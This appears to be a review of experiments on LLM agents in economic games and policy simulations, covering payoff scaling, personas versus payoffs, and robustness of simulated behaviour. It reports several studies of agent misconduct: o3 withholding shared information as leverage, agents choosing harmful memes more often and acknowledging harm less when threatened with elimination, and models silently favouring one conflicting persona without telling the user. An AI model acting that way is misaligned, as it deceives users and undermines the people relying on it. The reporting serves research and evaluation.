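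The researchers wrote eight personas that described an agent's attitude towards risk and whether it intended to seek or avoid it. Fitted risk-taking rose steadily across the eight, and the researchers kept three personas whose fitted values were well apart. The table shows where players foraged in the second half of the solo rounds.

| Group | Players | Average location (1–9) | Standard deviation |
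|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 764 | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Agents without a persona | 100 | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Risk-averse persona | 200 | 3.11 | 0.88 |
| Risk-neutral persona | 200 | 4.45 | 0.52 |
| Risk-seeking persona | 400 | 7.18 | 0.60 |
| All three personas together | 800 | 5.48 | 1.89 |

Without personas, the agents varied about half as much as people. With personas, the pooled spread was wider than the human one, so a prompt can clearly give agents different risk attitudes. But about 88% of the pooled variance comes from the gaps between the three group averages, and only 12% from differences among agents with the same persona. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking averages are 2.7 steps apart, more than four times the standard deviation within either group. Unless the distributions have an odd shape, few agents can have averaged between 5 and 6.5, a range that must contain a good many of the humans.

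This looks more like a few clusters than a human population, partly because the researchers kept only three separated personas out of eight. A larger set of graded personas, in proportions taken from human data, might fill the gaps between clusters. Researchers would need to check the mix in each new task, since one that matches people at foraging may not match them at setting reserve prices.

Matching the spread would not be enough to make the agents interact like people. In the paired rounds, both humans and agents moved towards their partner's position, but the bolder partner moved further among humans and the more cautious one did among agents. People also responded to their partner's last choice, an effect Okada and colleagues could not detect in the agents. The weight placed on the partner's outcome, estimated from the choices, averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and it was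 zero or less for 42% of the agents. These results come from a single model, and its personas may have made it more rigid.

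## Does the amount of money at stake change what LLM agents do?

A payoff maximiser chooses whichever action earns it the most, so multiplying every payoff in a game by ten should not change its behaviour. This gives researchers a simple test of LLM agents. In the budget experiments, higher stakes made one small model less consistent, but even a perfectly consistent agent could become greedier or more generous as the sums grew.

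### A change of units

The test uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and instructs each agent to keep its total penalty low. The table gives an agent's own penalty.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 6 |

Defecting saves 2 points if the other player cooperates and 4 if the other player defects, so it is the dominant strategy. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number, λ, changes these savings to 2λ and 4λ, so defecting remains dominant. The scaling changes only the units, so every best response and Nash equilibrium stays the same.

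The scale makes no difference to a steady altruist either. An agent that gives the other player's penalty half the weight of its own will cooperate with a cooperator whether the penalties are in single digits or thousands, because λ cancels from the comparison. The scale would matter to an agent with a concern that doesn't grow with the numbers. For example, an agent that dislikes betraying a partner as much as losing 3 points will cooperate less as the stakes rise. At the original scale, it won't betray a cooperator to save 2 points, but at ten times the scale it will, because it saves 20.

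In a single round, an agent whose cooperation depends on the size of the stakes is not maximising its own payoff. The inference is weaker over several rounds, because cooperating early can raise an agent's total payoff if the other player reciprocates. The best plan then depends on what the agent expects the other player to do. An agent that expected partners to be more trustworthy when more was at stake could cooperate more at high stakes and still be maximising its payoff. The experiments ran for ten rounds, so their results count against payoff maximisation but do not quite rule it out.

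### Cooperation at ten scales

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) in English and Vietnamese. They set the penalties at their original size, one tenth of that size and ten times that size. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern. The researchers suspect that Claude maximised its penalties by mistake when tested in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. The paper describes the numbers as payoffs in one place and penalties in another. Reading them as payoffs would reverse the meaning of the two options, but the researchers' labels for the options fit penalties.

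Many of the same researchers then ran a much larger version, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). They tested five models at ten scales and in five languages, totalling 10,000 games. Each model played only against a copy of itself. The table shows how often agents cooperated at six of the scales, averaged over the languages.

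| Cooperation (%) | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

All five models' cooperation rates changed by more than chance would explain. Grok's changed the most, from 27.4% at the smallest scale to 91.0% when the researchers doubled the original penalties. In English alone, Grok's rate varied by 85.5 percentage points. Claude's varied by only 8.1 percentage points across the ten scales.

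The models also changed in different directions. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok generally cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. These changes partly cancel out, so the average over the five models varies by 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for a typical model. Reporting only the average would understate how much the scale matters.

Grok's results suggest that it reacted to particular numbers rather than to the size of the stakes. It cooperated 87.7% of the time at ten times the original penalties, 65.4% at a hundred times, and 86.5% at a thousand times, and these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. If Grok had simply grown more careful or more greedy as the stakes rose, its cooperation rate would have moved in one direction instead of falling and then recovering.

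The agents also seem to have had no chance to work out that the scale was irrelevant. Each model produced about 80,000 tokens (word fragments) of output for 40,000 decisions. Two tokens per decision are enough to name an option but not to write out any reasoning. Three of the five models are among their developers' smaller and cheaper ones. A stronger model that compared the options in writing might well be less sensitive to the scale.

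### Selfish agents that cooperate more

Each prompt in Han and colleagues' experiment included a one-line persona describing the agent as cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed their personas, GPT-5.4 Nano hardly reacted to them, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. Over all ten scales, Qwen cooperated 79.8% of the time when told it was selfish and 7.2% when told it was cooperative.

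Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story may explain this result. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the interrogator by betraying the other player. If Qwen and Grok interpreted the prompt that way, some of what the study counts as defection was an attempt to cooperate with the interrogator. That would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their response when only the numbers changed.

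Sensitivity to scale also varied with the language of the prompt, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties and then told agents to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording from an earlier set of prompts. It was the same at every scale, so the effect of scale within each language still stands, but the comparison between languages is weak evidence about the effect of language itself.

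### Do people respond to stakes in the same way?

Han and colleagues summarise human experiments that raised the real money at stake, usually with modest effects. Contributions to a common pot change little, and people dividing a sum with someone else give away a slightly smaller share. People reject fewer offers when the stakes are very high, and they become more averse to risk. Studies of the same game tend to find effects in the same direction, mostly when the sums are large relative to income.

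The models' responses were larger than people's, went in different directions, and occurred mostly at or below the original scale, where no person would see a meaningful difference in stakes. This makes it unlikely that the models had just learned from text how people react to higher stakes. The comparison is not exact, though, because a person whose pay goes up tenfold can buy more, whereas only the printed numbers changed for the models. A closer comparison would hold people's real pay constant and change the units.

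Nobody yet knows why the scale of the payoffs changes what LLMs do. Han and colleagues offer four explanations, each of which could be partly right. First, the story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so the numbers may have more or less influence relative to the rest of the prompt. Second, models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers. Third, developers train their models differently, which could explain why Qwen and Grok reversed their personas. Fourth, the models may have learned a distorted version of how humans respond to stakes.

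The researchers tested one small part of the second explanation on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while raising them from a tenth of their original size to the full amount changed it by almost 10 points. The extra zero is therefore not the main cause, at least in this model.

### Changing which action pays best

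A payoff maximiser ignores the scale of a game's payoffs, but it should switch actions when relative payoffs change enough to make another action best. Evidence that LLM agents switch in this way would support the assumption that they maximise payoffs.

Huynh and colleagues also varied relative payoffs, using a common-pot game in which three players each contribute 10 points or nothing. A player who contributes gets back 3.67 of the 10 points when the pot is multiplied by 1.1, 6.67 when it is multiplied by 2.0, and 9.67 when it is multiplied by 2.9. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more when the multiplier was higher.

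The pattern shows that payoffs affected the agents' choices, and the researchers describe it as consistent with game theory. But contributing loses money at all three multipliers, so a payoff maximiser would never contribute in a single round. An altruist might, but at the lowest multiplier only if it valued the others' points at least 86% as much as its own. The threshold falls to 25% at the middle multiplier and 2% at the highest. The pattern would also fit a selfish agent that makes mistakes, because contributing by mistake loses less as the multiplier rises. A multiplier above 3 would make contributing profitable, so it would have been a better test of whether the agents switch when the best action changes.

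### Offering to pay for right answers

Belotti and colleagues tested whether promising $0.50 per correct answer changed the accuracy of 23 models, and it did not. Their two-by-two design also varied whether the prompt told the model that it was a human participant in an academic experiment, in case this persona made it respond to money more as a human would.

| Average accuracy | Prompt rules out payment | Prompt promises $0.50 per correct answer |
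|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

A neutral prompt that mentioned neither payment nor a human participant produced 68.5%. An average like this could hide some models that improved and others that got worse, so Belotti and colleagues also looked at every combination of model and task. Most of the differences were within 10 percentage points, which is two answers out of 20, and models that did better on one task with the bonus often did worse on another. None of the differences between prompts was statistically significant. (Several of the p-values in the paper are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the raw averages are clear enough without them.)

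The study offered only one amount of money, so it can't rule out that a larger sum would have had an effect. Its tasks also didn't let the models choose between options, and a bonus may affect which option an agent picks when it is able to do several.

### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave agents that kind of choice. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds in a simulated organisation with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four pieces and earns $10,000. A directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask one another for pieces and send copies for free, keeping the original. All the agents are prompted to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue.

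Sending a piece costs the sender nothing and earns it nothing directly, so an agent that maximises only its own payoff has no immediate reason to send or refuse, but one that follows its instructions should always send. Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything others request, and submits tasks as soon as it can. Ten copies of this program completed 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

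The researchers then automated parts of the work to find out why LLM agents fell short. When the system made all the requests, an agent had to decide whether to help, so a low score pointed to withholding. When the system answered all the requests, an agent only had to ask for pieces and submit its tasks, so a low score pointed to incompetence. In another version, the researchers paid senders a $1,000 bonus for each piece they truthfully shared. In a fourth, they added three explicit steps to the prompt, telling agents to request, send and submit.

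| Model | Normal game (% of ceiling) | Requests automated (% of ceiling) | Answers automated (% of ceiling) | Change in tasks with bonus | Change in tasks with explicit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +190.7% | +82.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +74.5% | +99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +46.8% | +78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20.3% | +64.4% |
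| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +19.6% | +25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +9.6% | +20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1.1% | +2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −4.7% | +5.9% |

These are all 2025 models, and most have successors. The clearest case is o3, which could do the work but did not share information. It did almost perfectly when the system answered requests on its behalf and very badly when it had to answer them itself. The agents also wrote private notes, and 39% of o3's explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes.

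Withholding information brought o3 no direct payoff, as Yadav and colleagues stress, but its notes suggest that it expected to trade that information for other pieces, which would have increased its own revenue. On this reading, o3 was pursuing its own payoff instead of the group's, and doing it badly, since a group of o3 agents completed only 34 tasks. The researchers acknowledge, though, that such notes can be rationalisations.

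The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests, yet its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests. Unwillingness to help doesn't easily explain both results. The automatic requests, which went to every holder of every missing piece, may have been more than o3-mini could handle.

The bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to share, and it nearly tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks, still only half the ceiling. The bonus made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell slightly, but the drop is within normal variation between runs.

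Yadav and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate, while explicit steps help models that struggle with the work. By their test, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini were unwilling rather than incompetent, yet both gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. Only o3 gained more from the bonus.

A bonus can also work as a hint, because it shows the agent what the designer wants. The explicit steps gave o3 the same hint without the money and raised its output much less than the bonus did, so the payment itself probably affected o3's behaviour. For most of the other models, a designer would have done at least as well by writing clearer instructions.

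### When survival depends on earnings

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when they need money to stay in the game. In each round, an agent reads about a real news event, such as Will Smith slapping Chris Rock, and chooses a meme about the event and an online community to post it in. The agent earns karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. Some of the memes are harmful, for instance because they contain slurs or present invented claims about a public figure as fact.

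Harmful memes start with the highest karma in about 70% of the events if the agent posts them in a sympathetic community, but moderators remove 30% of them. Once the risk of removal is included, the harmful meme has a lower expected value in every event. The agents know that moderators may remove harmful memes, but they do not know these figures.

In the desperation condition, agents are told in the prompt that they must reach a financial target to continue. In a separate tournament, all ten models compete and can see one another's karma. They lose karma if several of them choose the same community in the same round.

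| Harmful choices (%) | Normal | Desperation | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6 | 44.4 | 23.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 31.0 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3 | 57.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral Large | 37.9 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1 | 60.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 72.4 | 84.9 | 91.7 |
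| Gemma3-12B | 78.8 | 89.6 | 87.5 |

Every model made more harmful choices in the desperation condition, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. After further tests, Sakib and colleagues attributed this mainly to the elimination rule, not to the threatening language or the rewards. In the competitive tournament, four models made fewer harmful choices than in the normal condition and six made more.

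The rates for individual models are probably imprecise. The paper says every experiment used 98 events, but some percentages do not match any whole number of choices out of 98, which suggests that some samples were smaller. The direction of the desperation effect is more reliable because it was the same in all ten models.

Sakib and colleagues argue that the agents overestimate the payoff from harmful memes. That may be right, but a threat of elimination can also make it rational to choose an option with a lower average payoff. Suppose an agent needs 100 karma to survive. A funny meme always earns 80, while a harmful one has a 70% chance of earning 110 and otherwise earns nothing. The harmful meme earns only 77 on average, but it gives the agent its only chance of surviving.

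The agents don't seem to have been gambling to survive. An agent doing that would take more risks when it was behind and fewer when it was ahead. In the desperation condition, agents chose harmful memes at a high rate from the first round, with no clear trend afterwards. In the tournament, agents above and below the median karma made harmful choices about equally often (37.2% and 37.8%). It seems more likely that the prompt changed the agents' priorities from the start, since most of them named karma as their top priority as soon as they were under pressure.

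Putting karma first did not reliably earn the models more karma. Returns fell for six models in the desperation condition and rose for four. In the tournament, nine of the ten models would have earned more if each of their harmful memes had earned the average karma of their high-quality funny memes. Harmful choices were more common just after a post was removed (63.3%) than after a round without a removal (34.5%), though perhaps only because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed.

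Some models also became less open about the harm. Each agent writes down its view of the situation before it chooses. GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk before all of its harmful choices in the normal condition, but before only 43% of them in the desperation condition. The researchers counted words from a fixed list, so this measures what the agents wrote, not what they recognised. When models judged 92 of the memes outside the game, they called 88% of them harmful, but under pressure in the game they acknowledged harm for 53% of the same memes.

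In another version of the experiment, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They mentioned harm more often, but they also recommended harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often on average than they had chosen them for themselves. The effect therefore does not depend on an agent trying to save itself, and an agent managing money for a struggling business might behave the same way.

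## What happens when an agent's assigned role conflicts with its payoffs?

Agents in a governance simulation usually receive a role as well as payoffs, and the two can favour different actions. An agent cast as an environmental activist, for example, may earn more points by keeping quiet than by campaigning. A payoff maximiser would keep quiet. If LLM agents campaign anyway, the outcome of a simulated policy depends partly on how the researcher described the agents' roles.

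Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested this in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, whose climate-policy game gives each of four agents a single choice between two actions.

| Role | Green action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Invest in clean production | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules alone |
| Activist | Campaign | Wait for a better moment |
| Citizen | Pay more for green products | Buy cheap products |

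The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with a payoff table and a matching story. In the 41 "green" scenarios, the four green actions together form a Nash equilibrium and the four other actions do not. In one story, for example, a carbon tax makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. In the 12 "tragedy" scenarios, the reverse is true. In one of these, a trade embargo cuts off the parts for clean production.

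The researchers varied whether agents received a persona and whether they saw the full payoff table or only the story, which gave four conditions. The industrialist's persona, for instance, describes someone who runs a manufacturing conglomerate, prefers profitability, and worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. Agents without a persona had only the role's label. The researchers ran every scenario five times in each condition, with one model playing all four roles. They used four open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

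### How often the agents reached an equilibrium

| Runs ending in an equilibrium (%) | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tragedy scenarios (60 runs each)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
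| **Green scenarios (205 runs each)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

In the tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium, even with the whole payoff table in front of them. The two Qwen models often did so once they had the table and no persona. Llama and Mistral never did. (Qwen-7B's 6.7% with hidden payoffs is about what four coin flips would produce, since one combination in 16 is 6.3%.)

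In the green scenarios, showing the payoffs to Qwen-32B without a persona reduced its equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that agents without personas respond more to payoffs, which helps them find the equilibrium in tragedy scenarios but disrupts their coordination in green ones. The claim about green scenarios is hard to accept, because the green outcome is an equilibrium there, and agents who read the payoffs correctly and expected the others to do the same had no reason to leave it. When the payoffs were shown, at least one agent could have earned more by switching in 83% of runs.

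Qwen-32B may instead favour the selfish-sounding option whenever it is given a payoff table, which happens to be the right answer in the tragedy scenarios. It may also have struggled with a table with 16 rows of four payoffs, which the researchers acknowledge is demanding. Either way, its 90% is weak evidence that it was maximising its payoff. Over all 53 scenarios, it reached an equilibrium in 33.2% of runs with the table and 74.3% without it.

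The paper also claims that personas bias which equilibrium agents select, on the grounds that over 99% of the equilibria reached by agents with personas were green. The experiment can't show this because no scenario has both the green outcome and the tragedy as equilibria, so the agents never had to select between them. The 99% figure reflects only that agents with personas reached equilibria in the green scenarios and hardly ever in the others.

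### Which goal was the agent supposed to pursue?

An agent that campaigns after its prompt casts it as an activist may simply be following instructions, although the paper describes its results as identity overriding incentives. The prompt describes what is good for the agent in two ways, through a persona and through a payoff table in which higher numbers mean better outcomes for that agent. If the activist cares about the environment, a table in which it does best when everyone pollutes describes its utility poorly.

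Suppose campaigning lowers the activist's payoff by 3 points, and the activist values having campaigned at v points. It should campaign if v is greater than 3. The persona implies that v is positive but doesn't give its size, so nobody can tell whether the agent should have campaigned. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using 24 personas that specify whether the agent cares about its own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. A researcher who knows these priorities can judge much better which choices are mistakes.

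In the condition without personas, the prompt told agents to choose "a best response to others' expected actions (Nash equilibrium)". Removing the persona therefore also meant asking for the behaviour that the researchers were measuring. According to the paper's appendix, agents who saw the payoffs were also told to identify a Nash equilibrium. If that included the agents with personas, they followed their personas over a direct instruction as well as the payoff table. That would be a stronger effect, but it would still only show which of two instructions the agents followed.

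Yadav and colleagues call a related problem the instruction-utility gap. Their agents could follow the instruction to share without lowering their own payoffs, whereas an activist agent that follows its persona in the tragedy scenarios gives up points.

One version of the prompt could have helped separate the explanations. It kept the persona but added "Primary objective: maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix" and an instruction to use the persona only for style. If agents then reached the tragedy equilibrium, the earlier failures would look like obedience to the persona. If they still failed to reach it, either the persona's influence was hard to switch off or the models couldn't read the table. However, the results section combines this version with several other rewordings and reports only how many different outcomes they produced.

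### What a score of zero can hide

An equilibrium requires the right choice from all four agents. If the industrialist, the government and the citizen always chose the action with the highest payoff for them, and the activist always campaigned, the group would score 0% in the tragedy scenarios. It would also score 0% if all four ignored the payoffs.

The industrialist's role and payoffs mostly agree in those scenarios. In one debt-crisis scenario, polluting earns the industrialist between 9.5 and 15 points, depending on what the others do, and clean production earns at most 3, so polluting is a dominant strategy. The persona also favours profit. One Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs did pollute, citing payoffs of 15 and 14. Another, which could not see the payoffs, chose clean production during an economic crisis, saying its role required it to balance profit with "long-term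 sustainability and corporate responsibility". The persona mentions neither sustainability nor responsibility. Both seem to have come from Qwen-7B's own associations with how a respectable company behaves, so the persona's wording can't fully explain the choice.

Llama and Mistral also responded to payoffs, even though their equilibrium rates were zero. With personas and hidden payoffs, all four Llama agents chose the green action in 27 of the 60 tragedy runs, and all four Mistral agents did so in 35. When payoffs were visible, all four agents never chose green together in either model, but they never all reached the equilibrium either. The paper calls Llama "near-invariant", which is true of its equilibrium rates but not of its choices.

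The 60 runs in each tragedy condition are also less informative than 60 separate tests, because they repeat 12 scenarios five times each at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little. The effective sample is probably closer to 12. The jump from 0% to 90% is large enough to be convincing even with a sample that small. It is less certain to hold in other kinds of scenarios, because the tragedy scenarios are all economic emergencies such as hyperinflation or a debt crisis. Each game lasted one round, so no agent could see how much its role had reduced its payoff and change course.

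The age of the models matters as well. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o did not. Llama's and Mistral's failure to find a selfish equilibrium without a persona therefore probably doesn't represent newer models, at least in simple games. Roles may still influence newer models, since Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 both cooperated often in Han and colleagues' interrogation game, which added a story and a persona. But that game also lasted ten rounds, so the roles may not explain all of the cooperation.

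### When a prompt contains conflicting goals

Models seldom mention that their instructions conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of incompatible instructions. Among the replies that followed one of the two instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged, by a keyword count. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines prompts that assign two opposing personas with equal authority, and describes how a model can recognise the conflict and favour one persona without telling the user. A researcher who looks only at the agents' actions could easily mistake such a choice for a response to the policy.

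When instructions conflict, which one a model follows can depend on where each appears. Every Qwen model that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed later lines over a conflicting policy at the start of the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's text). OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted. The climate game's personas also came at the start of the system message, yet they still seem to have influenced the Qwen models more than the payoffs did. This may be because a payoff table is not an instruction. Swapping the order of the role and the payoffs would be an easy way to check.

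### Same persona, different words

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also rewrote the personas while keeping the payoffs and actions the same. One version gave each role only a bare label, and another used stereotypes, such as a profit-driven executive who sees regulation as a threat. A third changed only the role names, for example from "Industrialist" to "Business Leader". Across seven versions, scenarios produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model, and some produced as many as five.

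The researchers attribute this variation to the wording, but models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. Their statistical test shows only that the four models varied by similar amounts. To separate the effect of wording from variation between identical runs, the researchers would need to run a single version seven times and count the different outcomes. The stereotypes also changed what the characters wanted, so a different outcome in those cases is not a sign of instability.

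In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test. GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two of these formats produced cooperation rates 76 percentage points apart, with 30 runs of each. The same change in format moved another model's rate by only 1 point. Layout alone can evidently matter as much as the presence of a persona did in the climate game, although GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models used in that game and its persona did not conflict with its payoffs.

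Personas can also have little effect, or the opposite of the intended one. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models positions from the board game Ludo and told them to play aggressively, cautiously or greedily. Most models followed these instructions weakly. Claude Haiku chose to capture an opponent's piece over moving to safety 66% of the time with a neutral prompt and 88% when told to play cautiously. The greedy persona had the strongest effects, probably because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home. This fits the foraging experiment, in which personas that spelled out an attitude to risk reliably changed how much risk agents took.

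### Altruistic farmers and taxed farmers

A designer who wants simulated agents to protect a shared resource can describe them as altruists or change their payoffs. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. In each of the 100 simulated years, nine farming households along the river each decide how many fields to irrigate. Upstream irrigation leaves less water for farmers downstream and for a lake at the end of the river, where households fish.

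In one version, LLM agents make the farmers' decisions. A system prompt describes each farmer as altruistic, balanced or "rational", here meaning purely self-interested. Each farmer also learns its past yield, the expected water supply, and the costs and water needs of each field.

Another version replaces the LLM's choices with a calculation. The researchers write down the payoffs for each pair of neighbours, and a program called Gambit solves for the Nash equilibrium. These payoffs can include a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause to others. A farmer's tax is

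τ × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields,

where τ sets the tax rate. (The published formula charges the downstream farmer for the upstream farmer's fields, which looks like a misprint.) With τ = 0.25 and four fields each, a farmer pays 0.25 × 8 × 4 = 8. A fifth field raises this to 11.25, so the extra field costs 3.25 in tax. If the neighbour had eight fields, it would cost 4.25.

| Household wealth after 100 years | Poorest household | Richest household | Farming and fishing together (%) |
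|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, altruistic | −1,204 | 1,638 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, self-interested | −7,133 | 2,850 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, altruistic | −2,250 | 1,782 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, self-interested | −5,250 | 2,494 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B, altruistic | −970 | 2,193 | 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B, self-interested | −1,215 | 3,250 | 2.6 |
| Solver, no tax | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3 |
| Solver, τ = 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100 |
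| Solver, τ = 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100 |

The prompts changed behaviour. When DeepSeek farmers were prompted to be altruistic, the poorest household ended with about a sixth of the debt it had when they were prompted to be self-interested. But at least one household ended in debt under every prompt, whereas with the tax every household prospered and both farming and fishing survived. Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts are less effective than payoffs at shaping behaviour.

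The comparison is less direct than that conclusion suggests, because a solver, rather than LLM agents, made the taxed farmers' choices. The solver finds the equilibrium by construction, so its results show what payoff maximisers would do under the tax. The climate game gives some reason to doubt that an LLM farmer with a strong persona would have responded to the tax. The tax also doesn't explain all of the solver's advantage, since even without it the solver's poorest household owed only 246, far less than under any of the self-interested LLMs. A fairer test would show the taxed payoffs to the LLM farmers and compare their choices with the solver's.

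The altruists' poor results may also come from a lack of information. A farmer who wants to help the households downstream still has to work out how many fields the river can support, because the prompt doesn't include that number. The tax builds the harm into each farmer's own payoff, so even a selfish farmer takes it into account. GovSim's fishers did much better once their prompt included a similar number.

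The prompts also had a less consistent effect than the paper states. It reports that the poorest household always did better with altruistic or balanced farmers than with self-interested ones, except in one case where two prompts produced identical results. The paper's figures include two more exceptions. QwQ-32B's balanced farmers left the poorest household with −1,504, compared with −1,215 for its self-interested ones. In a version where the LLM first described the situation as a game and then played it, gpt-oss-20b's altruists left the poorest household with −3,122, compared with −895 for its self-interested farmers.

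### Reading a simulation as a forecast

Suppose a ministry simulates a carbon tax using the climate game, with personas and hidden payoffs. The agents nearly always go green, so the tax appears to work. But agents with the same personas also often went green in the tragedy scenarios, where polluting had the higher payoff. Some of the apparent success therefore comes from the personas and would have occurred without the tax.

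Comparing policies is more informative than looking at one result. With personas and hidden payoffs, Mistral's agents reached the equilibrium in every green run, and all four went green in 58% of tragedy runs. Llama's figures were 100% and 45%. So the stories about incentives affected the agents even when they had roles to play. But the size of such a gap is not an estimate of how much a tax would affect real industrialists and citizens, since it also depends on the model and the wording.

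The choice of simulation method can also change the forecast. Shi and colleagues ran the Amu Darya model on the same river with conventional farmers who followed fixed rules, and again with a central authority that allocated the fields. The community survived in both versions, though with considerable inequality, whereas the LLM farmers drove downstream households into debt. The simulations alone don't show which version is closest to how farmers there would behave.

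Forecasting how people will behave requires evidence from people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with human players over repeated rounds. All five cooperated at a different rate from the human players, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which also played the climate game.

Ye and colleagues propose matching the checks to the claim. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest testing, one that claims to explain why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They also separate realism from robustness, since a simulation can look lifelike and still give a different answer when someone reformats the prompt. Given the problems in the experiments above, a study that uses LLM agents to evaluate a policy should report at least the following:

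- The complete prompts, including the text that replaced the persona in any condition without one, and which goal the agent should follow if its role and payoffs disagree.
- Results for several rewordings that keep the same meaning, alongside repeated runs of one unchanged prompt. Without the repeats, readers can't tell the effect of wording from chance.
- Each role's choices separately, as well as the group's outcome.
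- A comprehension test that asks agents which action pays them most, given what the others do. An activist who answers correctly and campaigns anyway has not misread the table.
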